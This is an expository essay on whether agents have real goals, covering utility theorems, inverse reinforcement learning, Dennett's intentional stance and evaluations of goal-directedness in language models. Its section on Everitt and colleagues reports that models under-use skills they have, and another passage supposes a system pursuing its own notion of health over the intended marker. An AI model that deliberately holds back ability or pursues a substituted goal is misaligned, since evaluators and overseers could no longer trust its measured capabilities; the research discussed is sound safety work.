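# Do agents have well-defined goals, or is "goal" only a useful summary of behaviour?

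## What does it mean to say that an agent has a goal?

A goal is what an agent's behaviour is directed at. A person runs to catch a train; a chess program gives up a knight to force mate. Each of these statements explains behaviour as a means to an end. Philosophers call such explanations teleological, and they have long disagreed about what makes one true. Some think that an agent's goals are facts about it, like its weight. Others think that "goal" is a convenient summary of how a thing behaves, and that some questions about an agent's goals have no correct answer.

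A cat waiting at a mousehole could have any of several goals. The most obvious is to catch the mouse, though the cat may want food, with the mouse as one way of getting it. It may also want to hunt, since well-fed cats hunt too. A biologist might say that the goal is survival. A sceptic might say that there is no goal to find beyond the waiting itself. On this view, cats wait at holes that smell of mice, and we use the word "goal" to describe how the waiting tends to end.

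### Three questions about one cat

People who give these answers may be answering different questions. They could be asking whether the cat has goals at all, which goal explains this particular act, or what all of its goals are.

It often seems easy to tell whether a system has goals. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau starts with a woodpecker hunting for grubs, which has a goal, and a pendulum returning to rest, which doesn't, and he expects no one to object to either judgement. Like the woodpecker, a cat chasing a mouse has a goal. If the mouse bolts to the left, the cat springs to the left, and if a chair is in the way, the cat goes round it.

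It is harder to say which goal explains the waiting, because "this mouse", "any mouse", "something to eat" and "a chance to pounce" all fit an evening spent at the hole. The goal is underdetermined, meaning that all the available evidence fits several incompatible attributions of goals. Experiments can rule out some candidates. If the cat is given a full bowl, eats its fill and goes straight back to the hole, hunger was not what kept it there. But if the only small, warm, running things in the house are mice, nothing the cat does there will show whether its goal is "a mouse" or "a small, warm, running thing", and it is unclear whether any further fact about the cat would settle it. The difficulty of choosing how broadly to describe a goal is called the granularity problem.

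A full goal set would be a complete list of the cat's goals, with none counted twice. Explaining the cat's acts one by one does not produce such a list. The list would also have to cover situations the cat never meets. It would need a rule for counting goals (does a cat that wants mice and wants food have two goals or one?), and it would need weights, because without them nobody could use it to predict how long the cat will sit in the rain for a mouse. So an observer can be certain that the cat is after something, and fairly confident that tonight it is after a mouse, and still have no reason to believe that the complete list exists. Some writers deny that there is any principled answer to what a cat's complete goals are.

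### Five things "goal" may mean

Writers from different fields also use "goal" for different things, five of which matter most here. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama treat goals as passing attractors in the loop between sensing and moving, meaning patterns that an organism's activity settles toward for a while.

An engineer may use "goal" to mean the target state of a feedback system, which the system returns to because it responds to departures from that state. Bedau's example is the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at a concentration of about 90 per cent. When the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys adjust how fast they remove water and the muscles adjust how fast they release it, until the concentration returns to that level. We can explain this without supposing that the kidneys represent the target concentration.

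A biologist may use "goal" to mean a selected function, the effect for which natural selection or a learning process favoured a trait. The heart pumps blood and also makes a throbbing sound, but Garson's *Function and Teleology* explains that creatures have hearts today because of the pumping. Garson quotes the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, who said that a cat has sharp, curved claws to catch mice. Lorenz meant only that the survival value of catching mice had bred cats with claws of that shape. However, a behaviour's function can differ from its goal. Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) discusses plankton that rise and sink in the water each day. The philosopher Larry Wright had argued that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, while the function of the behaviour is to keep up their oxygen supply. Okasha thinks the advantage more likely lies in avoiding predators,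 but he accepts the general point that an animal can direct its behaviour at one thing and benefit from another that usually accompanies it.

In psychology, a goal is more often a represented outcome. When a person exercises for the sake of health, her future health cannot cause the exercise. On the account Garson sets out, the cause is her present mental representation of being healthy, together with her other beliefs and desires. A cognitive-process definition generalises this by defining a goal as an internal representation of an outcome that controls action together with beliefs about how to bring the outcome about. By that definition, the cat has the goal of catching the mouse only if something in the cat represents catching it, and watching the cat may not show whether anything does. For example, Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which scan the terrain and then make long detours to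 their prey, losing sight of it on the way, as if they had planned the route. But experiments showed that the spider picks its direction at each moment by a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of view.

A goal may also be a stated intention, which is what an agent says it is trying to do. People have goals in this sense, as do companies that publish mission statements, but cats don't. Stated intentions are easy to collect, and their definite wording makes them look like the most precise kind of goal, but the speaker may be lying or mistaken. For example, a man may say that he goes to the gym for his health but stop going the week his friends do, which suggests that he went at least partly for their company.

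Finally, economists and decision theorists may use "goal" to mean a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. Of the five meanings, only this one would specify the agent's full set of goals and the weight of each.

### Policies and utility functions

A policy is a complete rule for what an agent does in each situation, and it can be described without mentioning what the agent wants. The cat's policy would specify what it does hungry or fed, in rain or sun, with the dog in the room or out of it. An observer only ever sees part of this policy. Even the complete policy would only describe behaviour, and the question is what justifies inferring preferences from that behaviour and then representing those preferences as numbers.

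John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied the second step in the 1940s, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They considered an agent's preferences over lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible outcome some probability, and in its usual modern form their theorem needs four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
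- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: mixing A and B in the same proportion with the same third lottery does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

If the preferences meet these conditions, there is a function *u* on outcomes such that the agent likes lottery *L* at least as much as lottery *M* exactly when

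Σ *p*ᵢ *u*(*x*ᵢ) ≥ Σ *q*ᵢ *u*(*x*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the probabilities that *L* and *M* give to outcome *x*ᵢ.

Suppose a cat prefers a mouse to cream and cream to nothing, and is indifferent between cream for certain and a 60 per cent chance of a mouse with a 40 per cent chance of nothing. If getting nothing has utility 0 and the mouse has utility 1, cream must have utility 0.6. Utilities of 10 for nothing, 34 for cream and 50 for the mouse would predict exactly the same choices. The theorem fixes utility only up to scale and zero point, so if *u* works, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both record temperature. Calling the mouse "five times as good as nothing" is therefore meaningless, but differences in utility can be compared. On both scales, the step from nothing to cream is one and a half times the step from cream to mouse.

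The theorem gives a compact summary of the cat's preferences, but no ground for thinking that anything inside the cat stores or computes *u*. A cat that preferred the mouse to the cream, the cream to a nap and the nap to the mouse would have no utility function. Someone also has to choose the outcomes beforehand, and the four conditions do not settle whether the table should have one row for "a mouse" or a separate row for each mouse, which is the granularity problem again. If the outcomes are whole histories, including everything the agent itself does, then any policy maximises a utility function that is 1 for every history in which the agent follows that policy and 0 for all the rest, but this function merely restates the policy.

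### Purpose as feedback, and two objections

The modern argument goes back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). They wanted to rescue the idea of purpose, which had fallen into disrepute because it seemed to require a future event to cause a present one. They considered only how an object and its surroundings affect each other, and left aside the object's inner structure. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. Behaviour is teleological, in their sense, when it is controlled by negative feedback, so that the remaining distance from the goal acts as an error signal that corrects the movement. A target-seeking torpedo therefore has a purpose of its own. A clock's maker had a purpose, but the clock itself has none because its movement doesn't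 head for any particular final condition.

Rosenblueth and colleagues give the example of a cat that chases a mouse by running toward where the mouse is about to be. Feedback describes this chase well, but it is a poor description of a cat waiting at a mouse hole, because the cat sits still with no mouse in view and no visible error to reduce.

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two difficulties of this sort in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959). The first is the missing goal-object. When a cat waits for a mouse at an empty hole, there is no mouse for it to reach any correlation with and no signal from a mouse to guide it, yet the cat is surely still waiting for one. The second is multiple goals. The same behaviour may stand in the required relation to several objects or end states at once, and the definition then counts them all as goals, including those the animal has no interest in.

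In later work, Scheffler used the example of a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at the door. A defender of the feedback account can say that the dog's goal is to get out because it would leave if the door opened. But suppose there is a hard frost outside, and the dog would turn back on feeling it. The dog is still trying to get out when it paws at the door, even though it would not leave if the door opened. Adding "provided that its goal does not change" gives the right result in this case but makes the definition circular, because it now contains the word it was meant to define.

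The feedback account has trouble even distinguishing systems that have goals from systems that don't. Its later defenders, among them Ernest Nagel, looked for behaviour that is plastic (it reaches the end state by different routes) and persistent (it makes up for disturbances). A marble in a bowl meets both tests, since it rolls back to the bottom from any side. Nagel replied that a goal-directed system must depend on several independent variables. Bedau answers with two pendulums that meet this condition. One hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with temperature, which varies independently of gravity. The other has a steel bob above a magnet, so two independent forces pull it back. Neither looks any more purposeful than an ordinary pendulum. Okasha concludes that no version of the approach has managed to exclude the marble, single out "the" goal of a process, and allow for a goal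 that does not exist, such as a salmon's home stream that has dried up. He thinks an account based on an inner representation of the end state is more promising, though he is unsure that it would cover everything biologists have called goal-directed.

### Realism and instrumentalism

Rosenblueth and colleagues never quite settled whether a purpose is an observer's interpretation or a fact about the agent. They wrote that behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", which sounds like a remark about observers. A few lines later they called the purpose of a voluntary act "a physiological fact". They argued that someone who lifts a glass of water to drink selects the purpose, drinking, and the muscles follow.

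Realism about goals is the view that there are facts about an agent's goals that do not depend on who describes the agent or why. A realist can accept that goals are explained by mechanisms. Nagel believed that statements about goals could in principle be replaced by statements about mechanisms, and those can be as factual as any others. Tugby, in *Teleology*, defends the much stronger view that things in nature have powers directed at ends, and that a mechanistic translation leaves out this directedness.

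Instrumentalism about goals is the view that saying an agent has a goal is justified by its usefulness for prediction, and means nothing more than that. The usual starting point is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which involves predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A stronger view is that talk of animals' goals is a human bias that science should drop. On this view, which Okasha also treats as a serious possibility, a tadpole's growth and a firefly's mating display may have nothing in common except that both remind people of someone trying to do something.

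Bedau objects to any view that makes a system's goals depend on an observer. On such a view, goal-directed systems would not exist without humans, and animals that nobody has discovered would have no goals. Someone's caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl also doesn't give the marble a goal. An instrumentalist can answer part of this objection by saying that goals depend on whether attributing them would be useful, not on whether anyone is interested. It would be useful to treat the undiscovered animal as looking for food, even if nobody ever met it, while treating the marble as an agent adds nothing to what we can already predict from gravity.

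A person can take different sides on different questions about the cat. They could hold that it is a fact that the cat has goals and that it is waiting for a mouse tonight, but still regard any utility function for the cat as a modelling choice.

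## Can behaviour show what an agent wants, as distinct from what it can do?

The claim that every policy maximises some utility function over whole histories has a short proof. Let a history be a sequence *h* = (*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, …), where *s*ₜ is the situation at time *t* and *a*ₜ is what the agent does in it. Suppose that the policy π leaves nothing to chance, and define

*u*(*h*) = 1 if every act in *h* is the one that π prescribes at that point, and *u*(*h*) = 0 otherwise.

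An agent that follows π produces a history worth 1 whatever its environment does, so its expected utility is 1. This is the maximum, so π is optimal. An agent that departs from π with probability *q* scores 1 − *q*. If π sometimes chooses at random, we can give 1 to every history made up of acts that π might have chosen, and π is still optimal, although other policies tie with it. The proof assumes nothing about π, so it applies to a chess program, a cat that twitches its tail at random and a stone that does nothing.

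An agent is coherent if its choices fit a single consistent set of preferences. This requirement excludes less behaviour than it seems to. Even a cat with circular preferences among a mouse, cream and a nap has a utility function over histories, one that assigns 1 to cycling through them in exactly that order.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this construction in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018). He was objecting to the argument that capable agents must pursue goals, which relies on theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's and on the idea that a capable agent won't let others exploit it. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, puts Shah's argument in two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. So maximising a utility function isn't enough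 to make a system goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* applies the point to observed behaviour. Whatever an agent has done, it may have a utility function that ranks that history above all others.

Fernandez accepts that the argument is sound but thinks it misses a connection between coherence and goals. One way to make the connection is to prefer simple utility functions. "One for a win, nothing for a loss" fits on one line and accounts for millions of a chess program's moves, while a function that restates the program's policy is as long as the policy. A related proposal allows only utility functions over states of the world, such as where the mouse ends up, so the function can't reward the agent merely for acting as it does. Either restriction would give some content to the claim that an agent maximises a utility function. But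 the theorem includes neither, and the simplest utility function gives every outcome the same number, which makes every policy optimal.

### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

In reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000. In their version, the observer knows the possible states, how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and how much the agent discounts later rewards. The observer assumes the agent behaves optimally and asks which rewards would make its policy the best one available.

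Ng and Russell noted that infinitely many reward functions may fit an agent's observed behaviour, and that a constant reward always does. If every state gives the same reward *c* and the agent discounts each further step by a factor γ, then the total reward under every policy is *c* + γ*c* + γ²*c* + … = *c*/(1 − γ). Every policy is therefore optimal, including the one the observer saw.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of ambiguity representational. It covers rival rewards that differ only in units or zero point, and they also include the constant reward. A more interesting kind, which they call experimental, arises when the rivals really differ but the agent's situation doesn't reveal the difference. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square *x*. It may value only *x*, or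 it may also value another square, *y*, a little and pass through *y* whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip.

Watching the agent for longer in the same maze won't settle this. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that, even in the limit of infinite data, learning methods can only narrow the reward down to a class of equivalent ones. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that this ambiguity does no harm if all the compatible rewards lead to the same outcome in the application. Whether the agent values *y* therefore matters for identifying its goals, but not for predicting which way it will walk in this maze.

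An experimenter can learn more about what an agent wants by moving the walls of its maze. Amin and Singh describe one maze in which the agent heads for *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4, which shows that it values both and limits how much more it can value *x*. They then prove a stronger result for an experimenter who can set up any environment. She first makes the agent choose between pairs of states. Because one experiment can contain many pairs, each round eliminates about half the candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there for certain and a gamble between the worst state and the best, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. The same method gave cream a utility of 0.6 on the cat's scale.

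The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of *d*/ε, where *d* is the number of states and ε is the error the experimenter will accept. With a thousand states and an error of one per cent, fewer than thirty experiments would be enough. An experimenter who can only build walls has a harder task, but using several mazes still helps. Amin and Singh simulated a ten-by-ten grid with one square worth 10, five squares worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. The best method that used a single maze still misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to remove the ambiguity, and aims to apply what the observer learns to new tasks.

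Behaviour can identify a reward function if the agent behaves optimally in every environment, including unfamiliar ones the experimenter has just built, and its reward function stays the same across them. The experimenter still chooses the list of states, so the granularity problem remains. Behaviour also can't rule out a constant reward, one that is equal in every state. An agent with such a reward wants nothing, so it may behave in any way, including as an agent that loves mice would. Amin and Singh therefore define success so that the method doesn't have to recognise such an agent.

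### One policy, many pairs

Cats and people make mistakes, so *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption that the agent behaves optimally. It models the agent as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the agent's skill, bias and clumsiness. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. The paper assumes that the observer knows what π does in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

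Even then, any reward function is compatible with the agent's policy π. The proof pairs the reward function with a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. This matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf, because whatever they do, some compatible reward function makes the resulting loss at least half the largest possible loss.

Suppose that a cat sits in the hallway every evening and then goes to the kitchen nine times in ten, and to the sofa otherwise. There are at least three ways to explain this:

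- The competent cat wants to be in the kitchen and gets there, apart from a slip one evening in ten.
- The perverse cat wants to avoid the kitchen, but is so bad at avoiding it that it picks the wrong room nine times in ten.
- The reflex cat wants nothing. Something in the hallway sets off a reflex that takes it to the kitchen on nine evenings in ten.

All three explanations give the kitchen a probability of 0.9 each evening. (Armstrong and Mindermann's policies are deterministic, but a state can include everything that has happened so far, which lets a policy imitate a random one.) After a hundred evenings with ninety trips to the kitchen, each explanation gives the observed sequence the same probability, 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰, so by Bayes' rule the odds between them haven't changed. Feeding the cat first doesn't help distinguish them either, because the complete policy already includes what a fed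 cat does, and all three explanations can fit that behaviour.

Researchers often get round this by assuming "noisy rationality", which means that an agent usually picks the better option but makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. In the standard formula, the odds of the cat choosing the kitchen over the sofa are e^(βv), where *v* is how much more it values the kitchen and β is how reliably it acts on what it values. Odds of nine to one require β*v* = ln 9, or about 2.2, but the observer can infer only this product, not β and *v* separately. Doubling one factor and halving the other is a change of units, but reversing the sign of both turns the competent cat into the perverse one. Requiring β to be positive rules out the perverse cat, and hardly anyone would object to that, but it is an assumption the observer adds rather than something learned from the cat's behaviour.

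### Why simplicity doesn't choose

Occam's razor gives little reason to reject the perverse cat, though the hypothesis looks far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. By this measure, the perverse cat is barely more complex than the competent one. For any planner *p*, define −*p* as the planner that does with a reward *R* what *p* would do with −*R*. Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π, so a programmer can turn the competent cat into the perverse one by adding two minus signs.

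The program for the reflex cat is at most a few lines longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair of planner and reward function. Running the planner of the simplest compatible pair on its reward function gives π. A few more lines then produce a planner that ignores its input and always returns π, and a reward function that is zero everywhere. The same method yields a cat that wants to do exactly what it does and never fails. Its reward function is again the trivial utility function, but it scores single acts instead of whole histories.

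Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair we would endorse is more complex than these degenerate ones. One reason they give is that a realistic planner has to contain a lot of numerical detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A planner for those people would have to specify the size of the effect, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The other reason is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people gave different answers about what it would be rational to do in a well-known decision puzzle, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A pair that matched "our" judgement of rationality would have to record whose judgement it was, and π doesn't contain that information.

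The conjecture seems plausible, but the general conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if the endorsed pair were as short as the degenerate ones, simplicity couldn't choose between them, and the tie would always include the pair with both signs reversed. A better objection is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the program for the competent cat is "0" and every other program is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this and assume a reasonable language, meaning one in which simple operations such as reversing a sign have short programs. Choosing the invented language instead would assume the answer in advance.

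Other measures of simplicity work no better. If running time counts as well as length, the reflex cat is still about as simple as before, because its planner only has to run π. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone favours the reflex cat, whose reward is zero. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the standard degenerate pairs, but allows mixtures in which the cat is a reflex machine in half of all situations and infallible in the rest.

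Yet people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They also suggest looking inside the agent. In their example, Alice holds a full house at poker and calls. She may want Bob's money and be judging his hand by the probabilities, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be judging it by his confident manner. An observer who could read her algorithm might see which explanation was right, provided that its variables stood for what their names suggest.

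The result is therefore a problem for anyone who thinks that an agent's goals are facts about its behaviour alone and that preferring simple explanations is enough to find them. A realist who thinks goals depend on what is inside the agent, or on the history that shaped it, can accept the proof.

### "Can" depends on "tries"

Working out what an agent wants from its behaviour requires knowing what it can do, but its behaviour is hard to use as evidence of ability without knowing what it was trying to do. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that an agent that consistently fails may lack the ability rather than the goal. Similarly, a cat that has never opened the garden door may be unable to open it, or may never have wanted to go out.

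Saying that the cat could open the door makes a claim about what would happen in other circumstances. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, defend a conditional analysis of this kind for AI models, drawing on philosophical work on human abilities. Roughly, a model has the capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it tried. "Reliably" excludes lucky successes, and the "if it tried" clause allows for abilities that the model never uses. The analysis fits ordinary usage well, apart from some familiar hard cases. For example, it is unclear whether a cat can swim if it is so frightened of water that it could never bring itself to try.

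But trying to do something means having it as a goal, at least for the moment. If capability depends on trying, then an observer who doesn't know what the agent is trying to do can't say what it is capable of. The three cats in the hallway differ in what they can do as much as in what they want:

| Explanation | What the cat wants | Success if it tried to reach the kitchen | Success if it tried to reach the sofa |
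|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | the kitchen | 9 in 10 | 9 in 10 |
| Perverse | to avoid the kitchen | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Reflex | nothing | 9 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

The perverse cat spends nine evenings in ten in the kitchen, but by the conditional analysis it can't get there, because it would end up on the sofa if it tried. The reflex cat can reach the kitchen only in the sense that it would go there whatever it wanted.

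In practice, people avoid this circularity by assuming a goal. To find out whether a cat can open a door, for example, they put fish on the other side. If the cat opens the door, they learn something about its abilities because they assumed that cats want fish. If it doesn't, they can't tell whether it is unable to open the door or doesn't want the fish, unless they are more confident that it wants the fish than that it can open the door.

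### Ability first, willingness second

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use a more systematic version of this method on AI systems that produce text. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They first measure its skills on small tasks, and then measure how much of that skill it uses on a larger task that needs all of them. The score is

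goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full − random),

where "actual" is the model's average result, "random" is the result of choosing actions at random, and "full" is the result that the model would get if it made full use of the skills it showed on the small tasks. A model that does its best with poor skills can score 1. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had misjudged its abilities.

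The tasks involve stacking up to five imaginary blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading carries a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. There are four main tasks:

- Information gathering: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them. The small task is to estimate the height of one block.
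- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible. The small tasks are to list the possible arrangements, work out the heights that an arrangement would give, and pick the best one.
- Plan and execute: build the two towers as well, while a fifth of the actions turn into random ones and a fifth of the updates include a distracting passage from Wikipedia. This adds the small task of building a given arrangement.
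- Combined: the same again, but the model has to measure the blocks itself.

For the tower of two blocks, Everitt and colleagues added the errors a model had made when estimating the heights of single blocks to the true heights. They then had a simulated builder pick the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights, and repeated this 10,000 times. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. If the simulated builder averaged 18 cm and the real model 17 cm (invented figures), the model would score two-thirds, because it beat the random average by 2 cm and the simulated builder beat it by 3 cm.

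The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task at each number of blocks. Most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they appeared to fall slightly short on the tasks that involved measuring, though the gap was too small to be certain. The clearest sign of limited goal-directedness was that every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, and three of the readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be. The model said it should probably measure again, but it didn't, and it built a poor pair of towers.

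The goal-directedness score also differed from task success. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they built as well in this large task as they had in the small one. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when they only had to build, but no better than the others in the large task, so they scored lower. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, the model did far worse than it would have if it had fully used its abilities.

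These findings are good evidence that AI models can hold back skills they have. But they separate wanting from ability only if a small task takes less motivation than a large one, an assumption Everitt and colleagues state openly. If a model also made little effort on the small tasks, the researchers would underestimate its skill and so overestimate its willingness to use that skill on the large task. They also had to rule out other explanations. The models might not have seen how the small tasks fitted together, but judging by the logs they nearly always did, though in three of the four tasks they needed a nudge. Long conversations might also have worsened the models' performance, so the researchers gave the Gemini models the small tasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally still did better than on the large task.

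Everitt and colleagues also gave the models a goal instead of finding out what goals they already had. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or to finish promptly, and a model that measured each block once could be pursuing that goal efficiently. Everitt and colleagues make this point too, and compare it to the way animals trade off a task against saving energy. They found that the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and took this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. It may be, but all four tasks involved blocks, and a stable habit of brevity might produce much the same ranking.

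### Predicting an agent without identifying its goal

For many purposes, predicting what an agent will do next would be enough. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far an agent's past behaviour can predict what it will do when its circumstances change. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a model of how the world works, that it chooses whatever would bring the most utility according to that model, and that the observer can see this utility in the data. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the setting where it was observed. But the observer doesn't know how the agent's model extends to a new setting.

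Their main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments for a disease that is also affected by blood pressure. Among the 40 per cent of patients who have a certain type of blood pressure, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. Suppose that doctors want to use the system for patients on a second drug, which gives everyone that type of blood pressure. The system could choose either treatment, because nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent would respond to either one with their blood pressure altered, and the system may believe anything about them. If it believes that treatment 0 would cure them all and treatment 1 none of them, it expects treatment 0 to cure 80 per cent of all patients and treatment 1 to cure 40 per cent, so it will choose treatment 0. If it believes the opposite, it expects treatment 1 to cure everyone and treatment 0 to cure 20 per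 cent, so it will choose treatment 1.

Bellot and colleagues prove that bounds of this kind are exact. An observer can rule out a decision only if some alternative is better under every model that fits the data. This depends largely on how common the new circumstances already were. With the same success rates, if more than two-thirds of patients had already had that type of blood pressure, the worst case for treatment 1 would have been above zero, and the observer could have ruled out treatment 0. Watching the agent in several settings narrows the bounds, much as several mazes helped Amin and Singh. But if the agent knows that something has changed and the observer has no idea how the agent thinks it has changed, the observer can't use past behaviour to rule out any decision.

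The theorems' assumptions can be relaxed somewhat. If the agent's beliefs are approximately correct, with a total error of up to 0.1 on a standard measure, the two worst cases fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. An observer can still partly predict an agent that notices only large differences in utility, but needs a wider margin before ruling anything out.

The assumption about utility is different because it already states what the agent wants. Bellot and colleagues consider a system that has come to pursue its own notion of health instead of the marker its designers recorded. If the system's notion agrees with the marker with a probability of at least 0.9 whenever the marker indicates health, the worst cases are −0.64 and −0.82, so past behaviour still limits what the system might prefer. If the observer cannot assume any connection between the marker and what the system pursues,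 both worst cases fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and the observer is no better off for having watched the system.

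## Is a goal whatever best predicts the behaviour?

Bellot and colleagues' observer had to know what an agent wanted before its past behaviour was of much use, and couldn't learn this from the behaviour alone. On Daniel Dennett's view, there may be no hidden fact for the observer to miss, because a system has certain beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent with them reliably predicts what it does. Its goals are then the ones that the most predictive interpretation attributes to it.

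### Three ways to predict a chess program

Dennett describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone who takes the intentional stance assumes that the thing is a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

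Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) applies all three stances to a chess-playing computer. In principle, one could predict its next move by tracing energy through its circuits or following its program step by step, but the best chess programs of the time were already too complex for even their designers to do this in practice. An opponent does better to ask which move would be best, given the rules, the aim of checkmate and what the computer knows about the position. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when improving its program and the physical stance when repairing it. Dennett called the choice of stance pragmatic and set aside whether the computer "really" has beliefs and desires.

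The method works for animals too. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we expect it to go for the cheese, even if we know nothing about experiments on mice. This prediction depends on an assumption about what the mouse ought to want. Dennett starts by assuming that people want survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. For creatures on an unknown planet, he would assume that natural selection had left them wanting roughly what they need. Behaviour alone couldn't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse cat, but Dennett's rule makes that interpretation a last resort even before anyone has watched the cat.

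### The thermostat and the lectern

Dennett made a stronger claim in *True Believers* (1981), later a chapter of his book *The Intentional Stance*. He wrote that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On this view, to have a particular belief or desire is just to be such a system, and for the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour to include that belief or desire. The chess program therefore has beliefs and desires, and avoids taking a knight because it sees that it would lose a rook and doesn't want to. The thermostat has them too, and turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough.

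The definition doesn't let in everything, because Dennett requires that attributing beliefs and desires add predictive power. His example is the lectern in his lecture room, which could be said to believe that it is at the centre of the civilised world and to want above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but Dennett excludes it because everyone already knew it would do nothing, and he chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

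This reply seems to make having a goal depend on how much the observer knows. An engineer who understands a thermostat can predict what it will do without attributing a goal to it. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who knew enough physics to predict people particle by particle. The intentional stance would add nothing to their predictions.

Dennett answers that the Martians would still miss something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, the Martians can predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market, and a Martian who didn't see this would have missed a pattern that is there whether or not anyone looks for it. Dennett therefore holds that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it works is an objective fact. He developed this defence in a later paper,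 "Real Patterns".

The answer about the Martians is better than the answer about the lectern. If a lack of extra predictive power were enough to exclude the lectern from having goals, then for the Martians it would exclude people too. The stockbroker differs from the lectern because many different movements would have served his purpose, and describing them in terms of that purpose captures what they have in common. Jonathan Bennett proposes a related test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many signals, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. With a thermostat, one simple mechanism covers all the cases, so talk of what it wants unifies nothing that the mechanism doesn't already unify.

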